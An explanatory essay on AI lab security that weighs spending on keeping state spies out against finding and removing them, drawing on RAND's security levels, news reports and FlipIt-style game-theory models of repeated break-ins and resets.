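# Keeping Intruders Out or Finding and Removing Them: Priorities for AI Lab Security

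## What is an AI lab defending, against whom, and by what means?

AI lab security means protecting the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) against theft, sabotage and spying. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security and counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. The labs are unusual targets because a single file can hold most of what they have spent their money on.

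A lab can spend on prevention, which makes it harder or more expensive for an attacker to get in. It can also assume that a good enough spy service will eventually get in, and spend on finding and removing intruders. Both take money and staff time, so the lab has to divide its resources between them. The best split depends a good deal on what the intruder wants and what it can do once inside.

### What a thief can take

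The best-known target is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect weights, explains their appeal by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and the weights are the product of that computing and of the data and research behind it. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. These prices are for models from 2023, but they show that running a stolen model costs far less than making one.

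Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safety training a lab adds before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, says the models that labs keep for internal use include some that have no safeguards to remove and some that researchers have deliberately tuned to be as dangerous as possible, to learn how dangerous a model can get.

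Algorithmic insights are the methods, code and know-how for training models. RAND left them out of its study partly because they are harder to protect. A model's architecture contains far less information than its weights, many more people need to know it to do their jobs, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the highest level of lab security, said such a secret may be just a couple of lines of code. Defences that rely on the size of the weights therefore do very little to protect insights.

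The third asset is credentials, meaning passwords, keys and login sessions. They are valuable mainly because an attacker can use them to reach the other two. They are also the only one of the three that a lab can cancel, provided it knows they were stolen.

A lab cannot revoke stolen weights, because the thief can make more copies and store them in a country where the lab cannot enforce a court order. Weights have already leaked at least once, and arguably twice. RAND describes leading models as "irreversibly leaked", citing news reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A lab cannot take back stolen insights either, because it cannot make a rival's engineers forget what they have read. Removing an intruder therefore protects only what the intruder has not yet reached and what the lab has not yet made.

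Distillation and sabotage are related to model theft but distinct from it. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, which takes many queries but no break-in, so there is no intruder to evict. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Sabotage is more closely related to theft, because an intruder who can quietly copy a model may well be able to tamper with it too. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap counts sabotage and manipulation of the company's models as security problems alongside theft.

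### Who wants it, and how well the labs are protected

On 8 December 2026 the NSA stated that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The agency had its own reasons for making the statement, which appeared to respond to press reports that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that labs had paused such work under its pressure, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026).

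Former officials had told Congress much the same in the summer, before that dispute. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that if you are China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said that the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. The White House has directed security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. All this is good evidence that spies are trying, but much weaker evidence about how often they succeed.

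Spies vary widely in ability. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a lab could probably stop. The classes apply to operations rather than to the groups that run them, so the same spy service can run a routine operation in OC4 and one that its government considers a top priority in OC5.

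| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
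| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, which the top nations can mount over 100 times a year (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first (OC5) | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

The top level is defined more cautiously than the rest, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged this level, SL5, to be out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the latter are right, money spent on keeping a determined state out achieves very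 little, which strengthens the case for finding and removing intruders.

RAND's 2024 scale is also out of date, because its classes tie ability to resources and AI has reduced the resources a skilled attack takes. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A hobbyist with a good agent may no longer belong in OC1. The SL3 checklist might therefore stop fewer of the attackers it was designed to stop than it did two years ago, though nobody seems to have measured this.

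The latest estimate puts both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that Faisal (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputed the estimate, saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. Still, the estimate fits earlier ones. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts them at roughly SL3, with a few measures that point towards SL4, such as Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth.

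These are outsiders' judgements, and quotes from former officials do not make them firmer. Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is stronger evidence. According to Faisal, the company said that its present safeguards don't cover two kinds of attacker: sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). In its view, none of the leading AI developers has reached that level of protection. A lab in this position cannot count on keeping a capable state out.

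Moving up the scale has drawbacks besides the expense. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such steps could slow the development of new models, a serious drawback for a lab racing its competitors.

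### The course of an intrusion

An intrusion begins with first entry, the moment an attacker gains access to a lab's systems, premises or staff. RAND lists 38 methods of attack that can help a thief reach the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Many are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

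In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). The news report it links to describes hackers who used Claude tools, reached the company's internal code and left a harmless proposed change there as proof. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes what looks like the same effort as part of a bug-hunting programme, so the intruders were friendly and stopped where a spy would have stayed.

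Settling in means turning entry into a foothold, which is access that the attacker keeps. A hijacked account makes a poor foothold because its owner may change the password at any time. Hidden software lasts longer, and a person on the staff may too. States invest in footholds on a large scale. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of "implants", both physical and digital.

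The first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder moves through the network, collecting more credentials, gaining wider permissions and looking for a less closely guarded copy of the weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

The intruder's next step is copying, which takes much longer for weights than for insights. Two terabytes of weights would take under six hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, or about 23 days at one megabyte per second, a rate that might escape notice. An insight that fits in a few lines of code would copy almost instantly at either speed. An intruder who keeps a working foothold can also wait and copy the next model.

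A lab may discover an intruder through its own monitoring or an outsider's tip, or it may never do so. Dwell time is the time between entry and discovery. RAND states that most advanced intruders persist undetected for years, but it cites a 2017 study of the lifespan of zero-day flaws rather than of intrusions, so the claim is best taken loosely. Perhaps more tellingly, national security experts told RAND in interviews that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Records of known cases will therefore tend to leave out the most skilful intruders.

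The last stage is eviction, which is hard because the lab must remove every foothold. If it closes three hidden entrances but misses a fourth, the intruder still has access and will probably be more careful.

Real cases do not always follow this order. A recruited employee has entry and a foothold from the first day, and may copy information by remembering what was said in a meeting.

### Four kinds of spending

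Prevention aims to stop an attacker from first gaining access. It includes prompt software updates, physical login keys, guards at data centres, and checks on suppliers and new staff. If it succeeds, the later stages of the attack don't happen.

Containment limits where an intruder who is already inside can move and what they can copy out. Examples include SL3's copy-resistant software, isolated networks, and limits on how fast data can leave. Containment works even when nobody suspects an intruder. But RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. And a limit that stretches the copying from six hours to 23 days helps most if somebody is watching for intruders during that time.

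Detection aims to shorten an intruder's dwell time. Labs can search their logs for odd behaviour, plant decoys that no honest employee would touch, and compare running systems with a trusted reference copy. Detection does not stop an intruder by itself, so its value depends on how fast the lab acts on an alarm and whether that action works.

The fourth kind is eviction, together with two measures that a lab can take without first detecting an intruder. A clean-room rebuild reconstructs systems from sources that the lab believes the attacker never touched. Insider rotation moves people out of sensitive posts on a schedule, so that an employee recruited by an attacker doesn't keep access for long. Both can remove an intruder nobody has noticed, which makes them attractive against a state that is good at hiding. They are expensive because the lab has to carry them out whether or not there is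 an intruder to remove.

Security budgets do not divide cleanly between prevention and containment. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Such a cut would serve both purposes equally, because a spy service would have fewer employees worth recruiting and most hijacked accounts would not bring an intruder close to the weights.

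## Why might one break-in give an attacker every later model?

Suppose a spy service breaks into an AI lab this winter, copies the newest model and leaves hidden software behind. When the lab finishes a better model in the spring, the service is already inside and can copy that one too. The break-in itself then matters less than how long the intruder stays. Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

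1. A top state spy service that wants to get into a leading AI lab will eventually manage it.
2. Its foothold can last longer than one generation of models.
3. Later models will be worth far more to a thief than today's.
4. The lab can find and remove the intruder at a cost it can bear.

The conclusion is that the next dollar of the lab's security budget should go to detecting and removing intruders. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Several well-known works contain parts of it, but most of them go on to recommend stronger barriers, which is some reason to be cautious about the conclusion.

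The four premises don't support the strong version of the conclusion, that labs should cut spending on prevention to pay for removal. Even if a state is certain to get in eventually, a lab is far better off being entered once in ten years than every month. A spy service that has just lost its foothold will also try again, and how soon it gets back in depends on prevention. To justify cuts, someone would have to show that prevention hardly changes how often attackers get in. The most pessimistic of RAND's experts believe roughly this about the most capable states' top-priority operations, but not about ordinary attacks.

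The moderate version leaves existing prevention alone and shifts only new money to finding and removing intruders. It is easier to defend, but it still requires comparing how much an extra dollar lowers the rate of break-ins with how much it raises the rate at which the lab removes intruders. The premises don't include this comparison, and the result will depend on what the lab has already bought. If employees still log in without physical security keys, the keys are probably the better purchase.

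### Will a state get in?

Harris and Harris (2025) gave the bluntest yes in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The pair, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed over 100 specialists and called all the American frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access. In an earlier investigation that ended in early 2024, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If true, this is the most direct evidence for the argument, because it describes repeated theft. But the insiders are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out long passages of their report, so outsiders can't check much of it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relayed a more specific case, in which attackers broke into a top American technology company's AI data centre and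 stole intellectual property.

Other support comes from expert opinion. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) draws on anonymous polls in which security professionals at AI security workshops largely expected a state to steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, consulted a security expert for "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The expert thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if it made this its top priority.

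People often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Its counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, painters and gamblers, and one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. Soviet spies still penetrated the project, according to FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*. This supports the belief that a determined state will get in, but it counts against the rest of the argument, because the agents assigned to find spies also failed.

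Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disputes the premise as far as weights are concerned. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he responds to people who think that labs can't stop theft by states, or can't do so without ruinous delay. He compares weights to the private keys that underpin secure websites, which their owners routinely keep safe even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Few people need to handle such a key directly, and he thinks the same is true of weights.

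Part of this disagreement comes from the phrase "get in", which covers anything from reading one employee's email to copying the weights. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. But being able to use a model is very different from having its weights. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work in the labs doesn't require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. He also said that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract the weights. A state is therefore very likely to get into some part of a lab, but much less certain to reach the weights.

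### Will the intruder still be there for the next model?

The leading labs release new models several times a year, so an attacker who keeps access for a few months may get later models too. State hackers have stayed in other networks for longer than that. Brundage cites reports that attackers have penetrated American critical infrastructure so thoroughly that defenders will need years just to understand the damage. AI may lengthen such stays. Google has reported that Chinese hackers are placing AI on networks they breach and that it helps them stay hidden, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026).

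But an intruder who is never removed can still lose access to the lab's models. The lab may train its next model in a different data centre, under new credentials, which would make software hidden in the old one of little use. A recruited employee may change teams.

For example, Dean forecast that about 2,000 people at the leading American lab would have access to important recent secrets through 2026, and that the share working for China, willingly or under pressure, would peak at 1%, or about 20 people. He took his starting rate of 0.5% from the Manhattan Project. In 2027 the lab cuts the number with access to about 200 and then to about 100, and the last spy loses access in the second cut without anyone having to catch them. But if the lab chose at random who kept access in that cut, a single spy would have an even chance of being among them, so the forecast relies on either good vetting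 or luck.

### How much more is the next model worth?

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China. He feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because the thief could use it to build something better. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the leading American lab, "OpenBrain", makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast with its model Agent-1 as it would without AI, twice as fast with an improved Agent-1, and three times as fast with Agent-2. These numbers are guesses made for a story, but they show how each model could be more useful to a thief than the one before.

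The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that internal models matter more than released ones, partly because some of them speed up AI research. An intruder who is already in the lab's systems when it trains such a model could steal it before its release.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If he is right, Chinese labs would match a newly stolen model on their own within a year, and a thief who wanted to stay ahead would have to return for newer ones. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China may well have very good models it hasn't shown. If so, a stolen model would lose its value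 even sooner.

The premise fails if one stolen model is enough for the thief to do the rest alone, or if progress slows so much that the next model is hardly better. It also weakens if the thief lacks the computing power to use what it steals. Harris and Harris argued that a country with far more computing power than the thief could get better results from the same weights.

A firm that can copy much of a released model's knowledge by questioning it, a practice called distillation, has less reason to steal the model's weights. The six Chinese firms accused of distillation have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since late 2024, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026). The agencies call the practice the core of the firms' development strategy. But a firm can't question a model that the lab keeps to itself, so distillation is a poor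 substitute for stealing internal models.

### Can the lab get the intruder out?

This premise has the least support. None of these papers shows that a lab could remove a state intruder or estimates the cost of doing so, and some of their evidence counts against the premise.

Harris and Harris knew of several teams studying whether an existing data centre could be upgraded to withstand attacks by a top state, and the teams' preliminary answer was no. One reason for concern is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and runs even when the server is off. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them. An intruder hidden in such a chip could survive if the lab wiped the server and reinstalled its software, and a replacement from a compromised supplier might let the intruder back in. Upgrading a data centre to the highest standard is a different task from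 evicting one spy service, but both are harder because the lab can't fully inspect its hardware.

Whether a slowdown in research is acceptable depends on who bears it. Brundage considered a security measure untenable if it slowed a company's research by 50%. Aschenbrenner suggested that even a 10% slowdown might hurt a lab that acted alone, although the country would gain if every lab accepted it. Both figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but they suggest that a lab might refuse an effective removal plan just because its competitors aren't doing the same.

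### Weights have to be stolen again, while insights accumulate

An attacker with a foothold inside a lab can use it to steal every later model only if it stays undetected through each theft. Each new model has its own weights, so the attacker must copy several more terabytes to get it, and each copy gives the lab another chance to notice. If each theft had an even chance of exposing the foothold, the attacker would have only a one-in-16 chance of taking four models in a row without exposure.

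In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and routinely learn its algorithmic secrets, but the weights are harder to steal. China's leaders believe they may get only one chance, because the lab will detect the theft and tighten security. In February 2027 the thieves take Agent-2 in pieces of about 100 gigabytes from some 25 servers, and the active part of the operation lasts under two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, but the thieves still get the whole model, so detection helps protect only later models. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also includes spies in every leading American lab and an unsubtle theft of Agent-2's weights.

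If a lab makes its next model mainly by training the same base model further, a thief who already has the base may need to copy only the changes to the weights, which could take up much less space than the full set.

Insights are far easier to steal than model weights. Dean compared stealing two terabytes of weights in a month with stealing one kilobyte of the most useful secrets. He called this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give two billion. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some insights to another expert in ten minutes, and that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient.

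Insights also build on one another. Someone who has followed a lab's work all year will understand this month's discovery more quickly than a newcomer would. The current training code also contains the useful results of many earlier experiments, so an intruder who missed the spring's work can catch up in the autumn. Evicting the intruder can't recover what has leaked, but it prevents further theft. Aschenbrenner put the trend in algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the same result needs roughly a third as much computing power each year. At that rate, a thief who lost access for two years and discovered nothing independently would need about ten times as much computing power as the lab to match its results. AI now does much more of the research than it did in 2024, so the gap may grow faster.

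The argument that an intruder can stay for years is strongest for a spy who listens in meetings and passes on insights. But such a spy leaves hardly any trace, which weakens the case for relying on finding and removing intruders. A thief who wants weights has to do something much more noticeable, and may lose access as a result.

### What the nearest published positions recommend

Aschenbrenner accepted that states would get in and that later models would matter most, and he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research. Yet he mainly proposed barriers: data centres cut off from the internet, strict vetting, and research offices built to the standard for classified work. He also wanted constant monitoring of staff. He thought labs could protect their insights, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the key details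 of any one breakthrough. But he warned in June 2024 that labs would leak crucial insights to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the public record doesn't show whether he was right.

Harris and Harris came closest to the argument. They advised assuming that China already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have, but called this "a bad reason to keep leaking" later ones. They rejected the idea of a perfect fortress and wanted a counterintelligence team that hunts for threats inside and outside the project and attacks the adversary's own operations. But they wanted more prevention as well, including a new data centre with security designed in from the start and "excellent" ordinary security around it.

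*AI 2027* agrees with the argument about insights but mostly disagrees about weights. In its scenario, the government sends military and intelligence staff after the theft of Agent-2 to prevent another. In Dean's supplement, the lab then takes about a year to raise protection for its weights from SL3 to SL5. The theft leads to heavier prevention, which is the opposite of what the strong conclusion recommends.

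Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. He would focus on protecting the weights by limiting what can pass through a data centre's cables and requiring several people to approve any transfer. These measures would hold back an intruder whether or not anyone had noticed the break-in, so his approach is closer to containment than to keeping intruders out or finding and removing them.

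## What do mathematical models of repeated break-ins recommend?

Mathematics can show what a lab would gain by halving the number of break-ins or by removing intruders twice as fast, but not what prevention and removal cost. The gain depends mainly on how long the theft takes.

### Break-ins and removals as two rates

In the simplest model, intruders get into a clean lab at random, at an average rate of a per year, and the lab removes them at an average rate of r per year. A clean spell then lasts 1/a years on average and an intrusion lasts 1/r years, so in the long run an intruder is inside for a share a/(a + r) of the time. For example, using rates invented for illustration, if on average a clean lab goes two years before a break-in (a = 0.5) and an intruder stays for six months (r = 2), an intruder is inside 20% of the time.

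Either halving the rate of break-ins or doubling the rate of removal lowers this to 11%, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. In *FlipThem*, Laszka, Horvath and colleagues derive the same formula for an attacker and a defender who both act at random moments. If a lab's losses grew steadily with the time an intruder spent inside, the lab could buy whichever improvement was cheaper.

A lab that never removes anyone (r = 0) has an 86% chance of being compromised within four years at a = 0.5. Halving the rate of break-ins only lowers that to 63%, and any intruder who gets in still stays for good. This is the strongest result in favour of removal. But a lab that neglects prevention does just as badly. A lab that removes intruders after six months on average but lets a new one in after a month (a = 12) has an intruder inside 86% of the time.

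### When the thief keeps the copy

Removing an intruder doesn't recover the model weights it has copied, so the share of time that an intruder is inside is the wrong measure for weight theft. Suppose a new AI model sits on the lab's systems for a year and any intruder copies it at once. The lab avoids theft only if nobody is inside when the year begins, which has probability r/(a + r), and nobody gets in during the year, which has probability e^(−a). With a break-in rate of a = 0.5 per year and a removal rate of r = 2 per year, the chance of theft is 51%. Halving the break-in rate reduces it to 31%, whereas doubling the removal rate reduces it only to 46%. Even a lab that removed every intruder immediately after it copied the model would face a 39% chance of theft.

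If copying takes three months and an evicted intruder has to start again, removal prevents some thefts instead of only ending intrusions that have already succeeded. An intrusion has a 61% chance of lasting at least three months at r = 2 and a 37% chance at r = 4. The table gives the chance that the AI model is stolen during its year on the lab's systems.

| Time needed to copy | a = 0.5, r = 2 | Half the break-ins (a = 0.25) | Twice the removal rate (r = 4) |
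|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 31% | 46% |
| Three months | 29% | 17% | 16% |
| Six months | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Halving the number of break-ins roughly halves the number of thefts, however long copying takes. Doubling the removal rate squares the chance that an intruder stays long enough to finish copying, which barely changes a chance near 100% but greatly reduces a small one. At these rates, the two improvements are about equally good when copying takes three months, which is half of an intruder's average stay.

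Real copying is probably faster than that, taking about 23 days even at the slow speed considered earlier. For a theft of that length, faster removal would match better prevention only in a lab that already removed intruders after about five weeks on average. A lab that takes six months to remove intruders would gain more by halving its break-ins, and even more by slowing the copying, for example with a cap on outbound data. Moving from the top row of the table to the bottom cuts the risk from 51% to 15% without changing the break-in rate or the removal rate.

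Algorithmic insights are harder to place in the calculation because they can be stolen gradually or all at once. A spy who hears about one new discovery each week does harm in proportion to the time spent inside, so prevention and removal matter equally. Stealing the lab's current training code is closer to the case in the top row, because one quick theft is enough.

### FlipIt: a contest for control that neither side can see

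These calculations treat the rate of break-ins as fixed, but when a lab gets better at removing intruders, a spy service can try harder or give up. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this interaction as a game. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company that had suffered a serious breach, and the fourth was the cryptographer Ronald Rivest.

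An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, which could be a password, a server or a whole network. Each has a button that gives them control until the other presses theirs. Neither player sees the other's moves or knows who is in control without pressing, so some presses are wasted because the player already has control. Each press carries a penalty, and a player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average penalty per unit of time.

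In the large-scale version, the attacker's move is a campaign that thoroughly breaches the system. The defender's move is a system-wide clean-up, such as patching every machine, replacing all passwords and reinstalling the critical servers.

The game measures costs in time in control. Let d be the cost of a reset to the lab and k the cost of an attack to the spy service, both in years. If d = 0.1, a reset costs the lab as much as about five weeks of secure operation is worth to it. If k = 0.2, an attack costs the spy service as much as about ten weeks of access is worth to it.

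Suppose that both sides move at regular intervals, starting at a random point, and that the lab resets r times a year while the attacker attacks a times a year, no more often than the lab resets. Each attack succeeds at a random point between two resets, so it gives the attacker half an interval of control on average, or 1/(2r) years. The payoffs are therefore:

- Attacker: a/(2r) − ka, which equals a × (1/(2r) − k)
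- Lab: 1 − a/(2r) − dr

If the lab resets fewer than 1/(2k) times a year, each attack brings in more than it costs, so the attacker should attack more often. If the lab resets more often, each attack loses money and the attacker should quit. But once the attacker quits, the lab can save money by resetting less, which makes attacking worthwhile again. When d is below k, the only stable reset rate is r = 1/(2k), at which the attacker breaks even.

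The lab must also have no reason to change its own rate. Its payoff is highest when one more reset would save exactly as much as it costs, which happens when a/(2r²) = d. Substituting r = 1/(2k) gives an attack rate of d/(2k²). The intruder's share of the time and the lab's spending on resets then both equal d/(2k), so the lab's payoff is 1 − d/k and the attacker's is zero. These two rates form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

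| Cost of a reset (d) | Cost of an attack (k) | Resets a year | Attacks a year | Intruder's share of time | Lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 | 75% | 0 |

Prevention, such as better locks and more careful staff, raises k, the cost of each attack. Doubling k raises the lab's payoff from 0.50 to 0.75 and halves the number of resets it needs. Halving the cost of a reset raises the payoff by the same amount but doesn't change the number of resets, because the lab still has to reset often enough to make attacking unprofitable. A lab that cuts prevention to fund resets will therefore need more of them.

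In the last row, an attack costs less than a reset, and the attacker now has the advantage. The lab resets as often as in the first row, but an intruder is inside 75% of the time and the lab's payoff is zero, no better than if it never reset at all.

The value of what the lab protects also matters, because d and k are costs relative to the value of control. If AI models became ten times as valuable to both sides while attacks and resets cost the same, d and k would both fall to a tenth of their previous values. The lab's payoff in the first row would stay at 0.50, but the lab would have to reset 25 times a year instead of 2.5. This supports the premise that later AI models make removal more urgent. Such frequent resets would also make the disruption caused by each one a much bigger problem.

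A lab can do better than the equilibrium if it can credibly commit to a reset rate. With d = 0.1 and k = 0.2, a lab known to reset slightly more than 2.5 times a year would make attacks unprofitable. Resets would then be its only expense, leaving a payoff of just under 0.75. This works only if the attacker knows the rate but not the dates.

### Attackers who notice a reset

An intruder will usually notice a reset, because its access stops working. Van Dijk and colleagues found that regular resets are a bad choice in that case, because the intruder learns the schedule, returns immediately after each reset and holds the system almost all the time. To drive the intruder out, the lab would have to reset more than 1/k times a year (more than five times at k = 0.2), so that even holding the system for the whole interval between resets wouldn't be worth the attack.

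Random dates help because the attacker can't tell how long its access will last. If the lab resets at completely random moments, five times a year on average, it again makes attacking pointless and gets a payoff of 0.50. In simulations with the same cost ratio, the defender raised its payoff to 0.72 by waiting a fixed period after each reset and then a random one. The fixed wait prevents two resets in quick succession. By this reasoning, a rebuild that everyone at a lab expects each January is a poor plan, since any employee the attacker recruits could pass on the date.

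In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the game to key rotation, the practice of replacing cryptographic keys on a schedule. Their imaginary company has 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. An attack costs the thief $10,000, and each stolen key brings in $4 a year, so a thief who takes every key earns back the cost of the attack in three months. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than that, a thief who notices the replacements can't make a profit. Against a thief who doesn't notice, replacing them every six months is enough. At $1 per replacement, the quarterly schedule costs the company $4 per key per year, while each key a thief holds costs it $200 a year.

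A company can replace its keys less often if it has some chance of detecting theft. Bowers and colleagues also considered a cloud provider with a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any single key. A thief who takes thousands of keys then runs a serious risk of being detected, and the company can wait 248 days between replacements instead of three months.

This result depends on the thief earning so little. If a break-in cost a spy service $10 million and continuous access to a lab were worth $1 billion a year to it, the lab would have to reset about every four days under the same rule. Both figures are invented, but any plausible pair would probably give an interval far too short to rebuild a whole lab.

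Resets that frequent are possible only where they are very quick and easy. Bowers and colleagues point to virtual machines, simulated computers that run on shared hardware. An administrator can restore one from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation. A lab could reset many of its virtual machines every night and rebuild the physical machines that run them much less often. The nightly resets wouldn't remove an intruder who had reached the hardware or altered the clean copy.

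### Partial resets and gradual leaks

In FlipIt, a reset removes the attacker completely. *FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, drops that assumption. Its attacker takes over a system gradually and gains information as it does so. After a reset, the attacker keeps a random fraction of its earlier control, anywhere from none to all of it, and immediately starts again. The defender resets at regular intervals and can't undo any information leak.

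In one example, the attacker needs an average of 3.3 units of time to take over completely. If each reset gives up 0.2 units of control, the defender should reset every 0.87 units of time. If it gives up 0.4, the best interval is 1.47, and at 0.7 the defender should not reset at all. Faster attackers call for more frequent resets up to a point, beyond which resets give up more control than they recover. A lab facing a very fast thief would therefore do better to slow the thief down than to reset its systems more often.

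But the game still understates the harm a leak does to the defender. The attacker gets a one-off reward for taking over completely, which could represent a stolen secret, but the defender's payoff includes no matching loss, only a loss for the time it lacks control. This leaves out most of the damage to a lab that has just lost its newest AI model.

### Several ways in

FlipIt also treats a company's systems as a single object, so control of all of them passes between defender and attacker at once. In FlipThem, Laszka and colleagues divide the systems into several resources and distinguish an attacker who needs only one from an attacker who needs them all.

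An intruder with several hidden entrances needs only one to get in. Suppose there are three, and that the intruder captures each one, and the lab resets each one, at random times averaging once a year. If the lab resets them separately, the intruder holds at least one 87.5% of the time. If the lab resets all three together, this falls to 75%, without any entrance being reset more often. Closing entrances one at a time gives the intruder a chance to reopen one before the lab reaches the last.

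The advice is the opposite when the attacker needs every resource at once, for example if the weights could be unlocked only with three keys held in different places. With the same rates, the attacker is in control 12.5% of the time if the resources are reset separately and 25% if they are reset simultaneously. Replacing the keys at different times makes it harder for the attacker to collect a full set.

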